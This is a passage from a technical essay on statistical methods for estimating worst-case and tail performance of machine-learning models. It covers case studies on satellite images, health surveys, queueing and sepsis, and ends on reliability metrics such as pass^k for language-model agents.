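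In the example, the true variance is zero, but the groups' scores will typically have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The natural correction is to subtract an estimate of the sampling variance. A simple bootstrap, which redraws test cases with replacement to estimate a result's uncertainty, adds resampling noise to the original sampling noise and raises the standard deviation to about 6 points. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the variance from both sources. On an income dataset, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant disparities between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

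### Ways to allow for the noise

The simplest remedy is to widen the intervals. An ordinary 95% interval around a score of 80% on 50 cases runs from about 67% to 89%, which excludes the true score of 90%. Dividing the permitted 5% error rate among the twenty groups widens the interval to about 59% to 92%. The evaluator can also simulate test sets in which all the groups have the same true score. In this example, the lowest group score is 76% or below in about 6% of simulations and 74% or below in 2%, so only a minimum of 74% or lower is evidence at the 5% level that the groups differ.

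Shrinkage moves each group's score towards the overall score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{overall} + \frac{v}{v+s^2}\,(\text{observed} - \text{overall}),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the true accuracies and $s^2$ is the sampling variance. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, an observed 80% becomes about 85%. The drawback is that a small group with a real problem gets a better score than it deserves.

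Pooling uses what groups have in common. Twenty groups made from four age bands and five regions need only eight parameters if age and region have separate, additive effects. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates from this kind of modelling even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *SureMap* (2024) also uses an additive structure, and extends the pooling to several clients who evaluate the same model on their own data. But an additive model misses a failure that occurs only in one combination of attributes, as happened with age and race in the warfarin data. The structured regression paper recommends goodness-of-fit tests to check whether the simpler structure is adequate.

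Another approach is to create more test cases. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generative model on the test set and used it to produce synthetic cases for small groups. They report that this gave more accurate estimates than the real cases alone. The synthetic cases contain no new information, so any gain must come from patterns the generator learned from the larger groups. They acknowledge that an imperfect generator can add noise, and they train several generators to measure this uncertainty.

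The cleanest remedy is to score the worst group on data not used to choose it. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* does this by finding the extreme groups on some folds of the data and scoring them on another. In the example, whichever group came out worst would then score 90% on average. If the groups differ, noise will sometimes make the wrong one look worst, so the fresh score on average overestimates the worst group's true score. The original minimum on average underestimates it, so reporting both gives a rough range.

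### Estimating conditional risk in two stages

When the attributes $Z$ include a continuous variable, such as age, there is no list of groups to score. Li and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the evaluated model's loss from $Z$. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the test cases into folds, for example five folds of 400, and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, fit a model $\hat\mu(Z)$ that predicts each case's loss, and find the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile $\hat q$ of its predictions. This is the estimate of the conditional risk. Finding the quantile needs only the attributes, so unlabelled cases can help.
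3. On the fold set aside, take the tail average of the predictions.
4. Correct it by comparing predictions with actual losses in the predicted tail.
5. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn and average the results.

For a fold of $n$ cases with losses $\ell_i$, the estimate is

$$\underbrace{\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta)_+\Big\}}_{\text{tail average of predictions}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i:\,\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat q}(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i))}_{\text{correction}}.$$

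The correction matters because flexible prediction models tend to pull high risks towards the average. Suppose $\hat\mu$ predicts an error rate of 60% for model B's tenth segment, where the true rate is 82%. The predictions for the worst 10% then average 60%, but the actual losses of those cases average 82%, so the correction adds 22 points. If the predicted tail makes up exactly a share α of the fold, the predictions cancel out and the estimate is the mean observed loss of the cases in the tail. In that case, $\hat\mu$ is used only to choose the worst group, which is then scored on fresh data.

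After the correction, the remaining error comes from putting the wrong cases in the tail. If the predictions are off by about $\delta$, the misplaced cases mostly have a true risk within about $\delta$ of the threshold. Their share is roughly proportional to $\delta$, and replacing a true tail case with a wrong one lowers the expected loss for that case by at most about $\delta$, so the total error is of order $\delta^2$. This is why Li and colleagues can prove that the estimate converges at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$ even when $\hat\mu$ converges at only $n^{-1/3}$. A wrongly chosen tail has a lower expected loss than the true one, so this error makes the model look safer than it is.

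They also give a standard error, from which the evaluator can compute a confidence interval. The square of the standard error is the estimate's variance. It contains the factor $1/\alpha^2$, but this factor multiplies terms to which only the tail cases, a share α of the total, contribute. For a bounded loss, the variance therefore grows roughly as $1/\alpha$, as in the calculation for 100 cases. The full variance is larger than in that calculation because it includes differences in risk within the tail.

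The theory assumes that conditional risk varies smoothly around the threshold, which is not true of B's ten segments. With so few segments, the evaluator can estimate each one's error rate directly and apply the capped weights. If the prediction model is too simple to represent the true risk, the error bound also contains a term that more data won't remove. This term is multiplied by $2/\alpha$, which is 40 for a 5% tail. The actual error may be smaller than the bound, but the multiplier shows why a small tail share requires a good prediction model.

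### The dispute over the threshold

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, proposed a closely related estimator. Their framework lets some variables shift while others stay fixed. For example, the rate at which doctors order a blood test can change while the patient population stays the same. In the simple case with nothing held fixed, their estimate for a fold is

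$$\hat\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\hat\eta)_+ +\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i:\,\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat\eta}(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)).$$

They estimate the threshold $\hat\eta$ on the other folds and plug it in, whereas Li and colleagues minimise over $\eta$ on the fold being scored.

Subbaswamy and colleagues call their estimator "debiased", meaning that small errors in $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\eta$ have no first-order effect on it. They give a proof that it converges to the true value at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ with asymptotically normal error, which would justify the usual confidence intervals. Li and colleagues argue that treating $\eta$ as a separate estimated quantity requires correcting for its error too, that the published proof is wrong on this point, and that the estimator "does not appear debiased". They add that the proof relies on Danskin's theorem, a result about optimisation problems,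 although the quantity in question no longer contains one.

A short calculation supports Subbaswamy and colleagues on the estimator, whatever the faults of their proof. If $\hat\mu$ is correct, the expected estimate changes with the threshold at the rate

$$1-\frac{1}{\alpha}P(\mu(Z)\ge\eta),$$

which is zero at the true quantile as long as no block of cases has exactly that risk. A small error in the threshold therefore has only a second-order effect. For a 5% tail, suppose the threshold is 2 percentage points too low, so that 6% of cases exceed it. The estimate rises by about 0.2 percentage points, far less than the 4.6-point standard error in the earlier example. The calculation fails when many cases share the same risk, and for discrete attributes Subbaswamy and colleagues add a little random noise to the predictions to break the ties.

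The two groups agree on the practical limits. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that estimating the risk in a small tail may require a large dataset, and that a heavily regularised $\hat\mu$ can smooth over rare regions of high loss and so understate the risk.

### How quickly a stability estimate improves

The stability measure, the size of the smallest shift that raises the expected loss to a limit $y$, can be even harder to estimate. Namkoong and colleagues replace the expectation in its dual form with an average over the test cases:

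$$\hat I_n=\sup_\lambda\Big\{\lambda y-\ln\frac1n\sum_i e^{\lambda R_i}\Big\}.$$

The exponential makes large losses dominate the sum. A severe limit requires a large $\lambda$, so a few extreme cases can determine the estimate.

They work out the consequences for losses with tails like those of a gamma distribution, where the probability of exceeding $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-\sigma t}$. Let $k$ be the shape parameter of the gamma distribution, with $k$ between 0.5 and 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst-case error over this class of losses falls as

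$$n^{-\min\left(\frac12,\;\frac{k}{\sigma y}\right)}.$$

The rate changes where the variance of $e^{\lambda R}$ becomes infinite. The variance is finite only when $2\lambda<\sigma$. For a gamma distribution, the relevant $\lambda$ is $\sigma-k/y$, so this condition becomes $\sigma y<2k$. The average loss is $k/\sigma$, so the exponent $k/(\sigma y)$ is the average loss divided by the limit.

| Limit, as a multiple of the average loss | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
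|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much |
| 4 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as much |

No method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. Namkoong and colleagues prove this by constructing pairs of loss distributions that have different stabilities but are hard to tell apart from $n$ cases. If the decay rate $\sigma$ is also uncertain, the error can fall as slowly as $1/\ln n$, so halving the error can require squaring the sample size, for example from 1,000 cases to a million.

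These slow rates apply to losses with no upper bound, such as log loss or waiting time. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so $e^{\lambda R}$ always has a finite variance. The estimate can still be poor if the test set contains few cases from the segments that would raise the model's error rate above its allowed limit.

### Heavy tails and corrupted data

Gamma-like tails are still fairly light. Costs and delays can have tails so heavy that the variance is infinite, and a few enormous losses then dominate any average. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, studied the tail average under this condition. They assume only that $\mathbb{E}[L^r]$ is finite for some $r$ between 1 and 2. The error for a single fixed model is then at most of order

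$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,n^{-(r-1)/r}.$$

As $r$ approaches 2, the error rate approaches the ordinary $n^{-1/2}$. At $r=1.5$ the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times the data. They prove a matching lower bound for choosing among models by their tail averages, so no estimator can achieve a faster rate in that setting either.

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases is corrupted, for example by wrong labels or faulty measurements, the error bound for a robust estimator gains a term of order $\varepsilon^{(r-1)/r}/\alpha$. This term doesn't shrink as the test set grows, and it is larger for a smaller tail share $\alpha$. In a test set of 2,000 cases, mislabelling 1% affects 20 cases, and under log loss these can make up a fifth of the 100 cases in a good model's 5% tail.

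The usual defence is the median of means, which divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. The median remains reasonable as long as most blocks are clean, even if the corrupted blocks have extreme averages. Mulumudi and colleagues combine this method with a cap on extreme losses. *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (Lovas and Tukora, 2026) extends it to sequences in which neighbouring cases resemble each other, such as sensor readings, and applies it to quantiles and tail averages. Its guarantees hold as long as only a small fraction of the blocks is corrupted.

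This is hard to apply to a tail because the tail has so few cases. An evaluator needs at least 41 blocks to be sure that 20 scattered bad labels spoil fewer than half of them. Each block then has about 49 cases, of which only two or three belong to the worst 5%. Capping losses also reduces the influence of real disasters, not just of bad labels. With only 100 cases in the tail, checking their labels by hand is a sensible first step.

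Heavy tails can also make the ranking of two models fragile. Mulumudi and colleagues construct an example in which one model truly has the lower tail average, but changing a single test case can reverse the empirical ranking. The probability of drawing such a fragile test set is at least of order $n^{1-r}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The example does not show that such fragility is common. The ranking can reverse because one large loss can change both the threshold and which cases count as the tail, as Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*. Their method adjusts a system while it runs to keep its tail average under a target. The guaranteed margin of error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, compared with $1/T$ for similar control of an ordinary average.

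### Choosing the smallest tail share

The evaluator can start from the precision the decision requires. The variance of a right-or-wrong loss is largest at an error rate of 50%, so a 95% interval of ±10 percentage points needs at most 0.25 × (1.96/0.10)² ≈ 96 tail cases, and an interval of ±5 points needs at most about 384. Dividing the required number of tail cases by the size of the test set gives a first estimate of the smallest usable tail fraction α.

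| Test cases | Smallest α for ±10 points | Smallest α for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% | 77% |
| 2,000 | 4.8% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

These figures don't account for variation in risk within the tail or for the prediction model's errors, so the evaluator should check the figures against the data.

1. Count independent units. If 2,000 scans come from 400 patients, a cautious evaluator uses the row for about 400 cases, and keeps each patient's scans in the same fold.
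2. Run the two-stage estimator at a series of tail shares, from 50% downwards, and compute a confidence interval for each. Stop at the last share whose interval is narrow enough.
3. Check that the cases in the predicted tail have clearly higher losses than the rest on the folds set aside. If they don't, the estimate will be close to the ordinary average at every α. That can mean that the model performs evenly, or that the prediction model failed to find the tail.
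4. Repeat the estimate with new folds, with a different kind of prediction model, and without the two or three largest losses. If the result changes materially, use a larger share.
5. Compare the result with the share that the application calls for, and fix α before looking at which model it favours.

If the application requires a smaller tail than the data can support, the evaluator needs more cases. Estimating the score on a 1% tail to within ±10 points takes about 9,600 cases. Collecting extra cases of the kinds already in the predicted tail takes less work than enlarging the whole test set, provided the evaluator weights them back to their original share of the population. When even that is impractical, the remaining option is to extrapolate from less extreme cases, as some evaluators do for rare outputs of language models.

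## Do tail scores pick the models that hold up?

A tail score takes more data and work to estimate than an average, so it is worth using only if it helps someone choose a model that does well after conditions change. To test this, researchers have to compute the score for several models on old data and then measure how well the same models do on data from after a shift. The experiments below are first demonstrations, published between 2021 and 2024 by the people who devised the methods.

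### Satellite images from later years

Li and colleagues tested models that classify satellite images into 62 kinds of building or land use. They computed tail scores on 11,483 images from 2013 or earlier that the models had not trained on. They used 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018 as test data.

They compared four models:

- DenseNet ERM, a neural network trained to minimise the average loss
- DenseNet IRM, the same network trained with a penalty on features whose best classifier differs from one data source to another
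- DPN-68, a network with a different architecture
- CLIP WiSE-FT, a version of OpenAI's CLIP model that blends its weights from before and after fine-tuning on the satellite images

The first three started from pretraining on ImageNet. CLIP's pretraining used 400 million pairs of images and text.

For the tail score, Li and colleagues estimated each model's conditional risk, using log loss, from the information stored with each image, such as its location, year and cloud cover. A standard model's performance varied little by region or year alone, but a lot between combinations of the two. In a second version, they added each image's correct category to this information, because some categories are much harder to recognise than others. This made every model's tail average considerably worse.

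DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. As the tail share shrank, the three ImageNet models became much worse than CLIP, by a widening margin. An evaluator who looked at these curves in 2013 would have chosen CLIP. The table gives the later results.

| Model | Accuracy to 2013 | Log loss to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–2018 | Log loss 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa 2016–2018 | Log loss in Africa 2016–2018 |
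|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

CLIP scored best on every later measure. Its 3-point lead in overall accuracy is far larger than sampling noise would produce on 22,108 images. The old averages would not have led an evaluator to choose CLIP. Three models tied on average accuracy, and DenseNet IRM, which had the best average loss, had the lowest accuracy on the later images.

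But the tie in accuracy was partly due to the study's design. WiSE-FT produces a series of models, each with a different share of the fine-tuned weights in the blend, and Li and colleagues picked one whose accuracy on the old images matched the other three. They note that the series includes models that improve on both old and new data. A practitioner with access to all of them would probably have found a CLIP model that was also the most accurate on the old images, and the average score would then have favoured CLIP, as the tail score did.

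Someone who knew how each model was pretrained could also have guessed the winner without computing a tail score. Earlier work had reported that CLIP performed unusually well under shifts in ImageNet photographs, and that models built on it did well on this dataset. Miller and colleagues had also found that pretraining can put models on a different line.

The choice of loss also complicates the result, because log loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. A model that gave all 62 categories equal probability would have a log loss of ln 62 ≈ 4.13. In Africa, all three ImageNet models did worse than that, although they were right about a third of the time. They must have been very confident in many of their wrong answers. The tail average may therefore have picked out CLIP largely because its probabilities were less extreme. Developers can often fix overconfidence by rescaling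 a model's probabilities, without changing its accuracy. Repeating the experiment with the error rate as the conditional risk would show whether the tail average also predicts accuracy.

Li and colleagues describe a drop of 30 percentage points for Africa. That matches the difference between accuracy on all the older images (61%) and on the later African ones (31%), so some of the drop may be a regional gap that already existed before 2013.

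### A health survey, 2015 to 2018

Namkoong and colleagues took the position of an analyst in 2015 who wants a model for the coming years. Using US National Health Interview Survey data with 396 features per person, they trained models to predict whether a person on a low income had visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. The models were a logistic regression, a random forest and a set of gradient-boosted decision trees built with LightGBM.

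They trained the models on 80% of the 2015 data and used 10% to adjust the predicted probabilities. On another 5%, they trained a random forest to predict each model's errors from a short list of core variables, such as working hours and nights in hospital. They applied this forest to the last 5% to get conditional risks. From these, they computed the size of the smallest shift in the core variables that would raise the error rate to about 44%, roughly three times LightGBM's average error.

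The stability values below come from the version of the paper that Namkoong and colleagues released in 2022. The s-values follow from them.

| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability (nats) | s-value | Accuracy in 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 | 0.53 | fell substantially |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | 0.49 | stayed steady |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | 0.38 | stayed steady |

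LightGBM had the lowest error rate in 2015, by 0.16 percentage points. Even with 10,000 people, an error rate of 15% has a standard error of about 0.36 points, so the average error gave little reason to prefer any of the three models. LightGBM ranked last on stability, and it was the only model whose accuracy fell sharply. The result was similar for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off for predicting a visit.

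Namkoong and colleagues traced the failure to one feature, the number of home visits by health professionals. Its distribution changed a lot after 2015, and LightGBM relied on it too heavily. The feature was on their list of core variables. If they had left it off, the stability measure could have detected the weakness only through other variables that vary with home visits.

The measure was a much poorer guide to the size of the differences. Logistic regression and the random forest were 0.26 nats apart but later performed about the same, while LightGBM was only 0.07 nats below the random forest and later did far worse. The 2022 table gives no confidence intervals for these estimates, which rest on two slices of 5% of the data and lack the correction step that Li and colleagues use, so a gap of 0.07 nats could easily be noise.

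All three s-values were also below Gupta and Rothenhäusler's warning threshold of 0.6, so an analyst who had tested only LightGBM would have found nothing alarming.

In the 2024 revision, published in *Operations Research* in 2026, Namkoong and colleagues use a longer list of core variables for the main result. LightGBM is still the least stable model at every limit they plot, from 30% to 50%. They moved the original ten variables to a discussion of the method's limitations, where they say the measure may be too conservative for fine comparisons such as the one between logistic regression and the random forest. They also call for a principled way to select the variables. The accuracies for 2016–2018 were already known when they drew up the new list, so its results can't count as a second test.

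### Which loss the tail is taken over

The most useful comparison of tail scores uses the same three models. Namkoong and colleagues first took the tail average of the log loss on individual people. By this score, LightGBM looked much safer than logistic regression, the opposite of what happened. The worst average log loss within a fixed KL distance was also a poor guide. When they applied both scores to the conditional risk instead, both ranked the models correctly.

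Averaging the errors of similar people before looking at the tail mattered on this dataset, but it made little difference whether an evaluator fixed the tail share, the KL distance or the limit on the error rate. Logistic regression's predicted probabilities in 2015 covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, while LightGBM's stopped short of both ends. That probably explains the misleading result on individual cases, because log loss penalises confident errors heavily. As with the satellite models, the tail of the log loss partly measured confidence. This is one dataset with three models, but the result agrees with the theoretical case for taking the tail of conditional risk.

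### Queues under simulated shifts

In their other test, Namkoong and colleagues compared three policies for choosing which type of job a single server should handle next. There are three types, and each job incurs a penalty equal to its weight (1, 3 or 6) times the square of the time it spends in the system.

The simplest policy is first in, first out (FIFO). The second, the generalised cμ rule, multiplies how fast the cost of each type's oldest job is rising by how fast the server handles that type. It serves the type with the highest product. Suppose all types take equally long to serve, and the oldest jobs of types 1 and 3 have waited 6 and 1.5 minutes respectively. Their costs are rising at 2 × 1 × 6 = 12 and 2 × 6 × 1.5 = 18 per minute, so the rule serves type 3. The third is a small neural network trained to schedule by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in a simulator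 with constant average arrival and service rates.

They simulated 100,000 runs of each policy under the training conditions and computed the smallest shift that would raise the average cost to 3,721, about twice the learned policy's average. The numbers differ between the paper's two versions.

| Policy | Average cost (2024) | Stability in nats (2024) | Stability in nats (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
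| Generalised cμ rule | 1,929 | 0.212 | 0.236 |
| Learned policy | 1,862 | 0.157 | 0.225 |
| FIFO | 2,346 | 0.039 | 0.108 |

The learned policy is 3.5% cheaper than the rule on average but less stable. The order is the same in both versions. However, the top two were only 0.011 nats apart in 2022, and every value has since changed by more than that.

Namkoong and colleagues then simulated five changes: a gradual rise in arrivals, a sudden rise, a gradual slowdown of the server, a rise in arrivals combined with a slowdown, and arrivals that rise and fall in cycles. They kept the old service speeds in the cμ rule, so it had no advance information about the changes. They report that it was considerably more robust than the learned policy. But they also call the metric "no panacea", because it may be a poor guide to how far policies differ when the real shift is unlike the assumed worst case.

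Some of these shifts are far too large to represent by reweighting the original runs. When arrivals sped up and the server slowed down, the plotted costs reached about 60,000, roughly thirty times the original average. The stability values describe much milder changes, so this was a test of whether a policy's weakness in the occasional bad run also appears under severe overload, and here it seems to have done so.

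This may be because the learned policy switched to FIFO whenever more than ten jobs of one type were waiting, a rule its designers added because the network had trouble with very long queues. In a surge, it would therefore have behaved much like FIFO, the least stable of the three policies. The result shows a weakness in this design and is not evidence about learned schedulers in general.

Namkoong and colleagues also argue that stability ranks policies more consistently than other tail scores. The rankings by tail average changed with the tail share, and those by worst-case cost changed with the KL distance, but stability gave the same order at every limit from about 3,000 to 4,000. This advantage depends on which limits they plotted. At a limit of 1,900, the order reverses, because the cμ rule's average cost already exceeds the limit, making its stability 0, while the learned policy's stability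 is still positive. The worst-case cost at a given KL distance is the same curve read in the other direction, so the two scores must rank the policies the same way over matching ranges.

### Predicting accuracy at a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested whether a tail score could predict how well a single model would perform elsewhere. Their model, a random forest, detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 17 features such as vital signs, laboratory tests and age. The data covered 278,947 emergency department visits at one hospital (Hospital A), and the evaluation used 10,000 held-out patients.

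They studied a shift in how often doctors order a laboratory test. For each tail share, they found the group of patients on which the model did worst, while keeping the original mix of demographics and disease. If they had let that mix shift too, the worst-case group would have had a very different age distribution.

Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, which had a similar population. In the worst-case groups from Hospital A, the ordering rate rose as the groups got smaller, reaching 23% at a tail share of 39%. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore predicted that accuracy at Hospital B would be no lower than the tail estimate at 39%. The actual accuracy was lower than at Hospital A and roughly equal to that estimate, well inside its 95% confidence interval.

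This is a good design because the prediction needed only Hospital B's rate of test orders, not labelled cases from there. But the test was easy to pass. Doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly, so predicting no change at all might have been close. Accuracy is also easy to score well on when a disease is rare. Sepsis affected 2.1% of patients, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

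The tail share was also partly a matter of choice. If test orders had risen in the same proportion for every kind of patient, tested patients would have become 23/11 ≈ 2.1 times as common at Hospital B. That corresponds to a tail share of 48%, where the predicted minimum accuracy is higher than at 39%. A worst-case estimate is also a lower bound, so accuracy at a real hospital need not fall that low.

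Subbaswamy and colleagues compared this model with a second random forest, trained to be insensitive to the way doctors order tests. The second model did better in the worst-case groups, and its lead grew as the groups got smaller, but the difference was statistically significant only at tail shares of 10% or less. This comparison confirms that the score detects the kind of robustness that the second model was trained for. But they checked only the first model against Hospital B's data, so the study doesn't show which model would have done better there.

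The worst-case groups did give hospitals useful information. The smaller the group, the weaker the association between having the test and having sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the first model would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of only when doctors suspect sepsis. They also scored qSOFA, a simple bedside checklist for spotting patients who are getting worse, on the same groups. The first model outperformed it at every tail share, so it would have improved on existing practice even in its worst conditions.

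### A tail that does not separate the models

Tail scores did not help choose between models in one comparison on the warfarin data, where errors varied by age and race together. The right dose of this blood thinner can differ tenfold between patients, and doctors usually find it by trial and error. Using data from 4,788 patients whose dose doctors had established, Li and colleagues compared linear regression, ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large coefficients), a random forest and boosted trees from the package XGBoost. All four models predicted the square root of the dose, and the loss was the squared error.

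Earlier research had found that linear regression was at least as accurate on average as more complicated models. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether it still did poorly on unusual patients. They defined the subpopulations using every recorded feature, including genetic markers and medical history. The linear model matched the others at every tail share, down to 5%.

They conclude that one can choose the linear model for its simplicity, which seems right. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would have made the same choice, but without knowing whether the linear model had a weak tail score.

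All four models did badly in the tail, where the loss was as much as six times the average. Because the loss is a squared error, the typical error there was up to about √6 ≈ 2.4 times the usual one. Choosing a different model from the four would not have fixed this. Such different models failed to the same degree, which suggests that the problem lies in the data. Some patients may respond to warfarin in ways that the recorded features can't predict, or the dataset may contain too few patients like them. Li and colleagues had no data from a later period or another group of hospitals, so they couldn't test whether the models would also hold up equally well after a shift.

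### How much the tests prove

Only three of these experiments computed a tail score for several models and then compared the same models after a shift. Together they cover ten models and policies.

| Test | Choice by average | Choice by tail or stability | Best after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | three-way tie on accuracy, DenseNet IRM on loss | CLIP | CLIP |
| Health survey | LightGBM | logistic regression | logistic regression and random forest, about equal |
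| Queueing | learned policy | cμ rule | cμ rule |

In each case, choosing by tail score gave the best option or one of two that tied for best. Random choice would have done as well with probability 1/4 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 6%. That would be fairly good evidence from a random sample of model choices, but these three tests are published illustrations of a method, and researchers tend to illustrate a method with cases in which it works. The tests also don't come from independent groups, because Namkoong is an author of both papers.

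The shifts in the satellite and health data were real changes over time, and Hospital B was a real second site. The people who proposed the measure simulated the five queueing shifts themselves. Simulated shifts can resemble the worst case more closely than real ones do, although some of these were far more extreme than the measure allows for.

The tests also include too few models to show whether tail scores rank models well beyond the first choice. Three models have six possible orders, so a random ranking would be perfect one time in six. With four models, the correlation between a tail score and later accuracy would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

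Existing data would allow a much better test. Miller and colleagues' 162 satellite-image models used images from the same source as Li and colleagues' four. One could compute a tail score for each of the 162 models on the old images and check whether models with good tails lie above the line that relates accuracy before and after the shift. With 162 models, the test could probably detect a correlation of about 0.22, although the effective number is smaller because many of the models resemble one another. Benchmarks that apply a fixed set of shifts, such as *ControlledShifts* for trajectory prediction, could also be used this way if their users first computed tail scores on the unshifted data.

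Such a test would also cover a case missing from the three experiments, where one model has a clearly better average and another has a better tail. The satellite models were within 2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, the two best health models were 0.16 points apart, and the learned scheduling policy was 3.5% cheaper than the rule that beat it. These results support using a tail score to choose between models with nearly equal averages, but they don't show whether a better tail is worth giving up a large advantage in average performance.

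## Language models and agents

The classifiers and dose predictors in the earlier sections always give the same answer to the same input. A language model often doesn't, because it picks each word at random from a distribution. An agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task, also depends on tools that behave differently from one attempt to the next. A single case can therefore have its own tail. Evaluators measure that tail across repeated attempts at a task, across reworded or disturbed versions of it, or across outputs that appear only once in thousands of answers.

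### Repeated attempts

τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced a score called pass^k. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, defines it as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds on task $t$ with probability $p_t$ and its attempts are independent, the average over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}.$$

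The similarly named pass@k is the probability that *at least one* of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k is a better measure for an agent that handles the same kind of refund for thousands of customers.

The evaluator doesn't know $p_t$ and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. Suppose the agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task. The estimate is the share of all possible choices of $k$ attempts that contain only successes:

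$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For independent attempts, this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. With eight successes in ten attempts and $k = 8$, only one of the 45 ways to choose eight attempts avoids both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a pass^8 of 0.8⁸ = 16.8%. The table shows the possible results of ten attempts by such an agent.

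| Successes in ten attempts | Probability | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |

The estimates average 16.8%, as they should, but 62% of evaluations would give 2.2% or less. The standard deviation is 30 percentage points. It would fall to about 10 points with fifty attempts at the task, and to about 4 if the estimates were averaged over fifty such tasks with ten attempts each.

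Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power overestimates the result on average, although it looks like a simpler method. If the true success rate is 80%, the correct value is 16.8%. Eight successes in ten give exactly that, but the average over many evaluations is 28.7%, because lucky runs raise the result more than unlucky ones lower it. Adding more tasks doesn't remove this bias. A smaller $k$ avoids most of the estimation error. For $k = 2$, the same eight successes give an unbiased estimate of 62%, close to the true 64%.

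### Two agents that both average 80%

Suppose a uniform agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while an all-or-nothing agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Score | Uniform agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^2 | 64% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 16.8% | 80% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Success on the worst fifth of tasks | 80% | 0% |

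Pass^8 strongly favours the all-or-nothing agent, while the tail average over tasks favours the uniform one. This is because pass^k penalises varying results between attempts at the same task, whereas the tail average penalises failures concentrated in particular tasks, whether or not a given task fails at random. A task that always fails lowers pass^k no more than it lowers the ordinary average.

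When the mix of tasks changes, the all-or-nothing agent behaves like model B. If the tasks it can't do grow from 20% to 40% of its work, its success rate and pass^8 both fall to 60%. The uniform agent's success rate stays at 80%. So a high pass^k on a fixed set of tasks does not protect against distribution shift. But a company that can recognise in advance the tasks the all-or-nothing agent can't do can send them to a person and rely on the agent for the rest.

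Retrying helps the uniform agent if failures are reliably detected and the attempts are independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. If two agents each fail on 10% of tasks, both will fail on 1% of tasks if their failures are independent, but on 10% if they fail on the same tasks.

### Capability and reliability

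Real agents fall between these extremes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the broadest recent study of how agents vary, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the latest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. The other was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50.

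Their twelve metrics cover four properties:

| Property | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether success, the mix of actions, their order and the cost stay the same over five runs |
| Robustness | how much accuracy remains with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures |
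| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The metric for consistent success is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac1T\sum_t (2\hat p_t - 1)^2,$$

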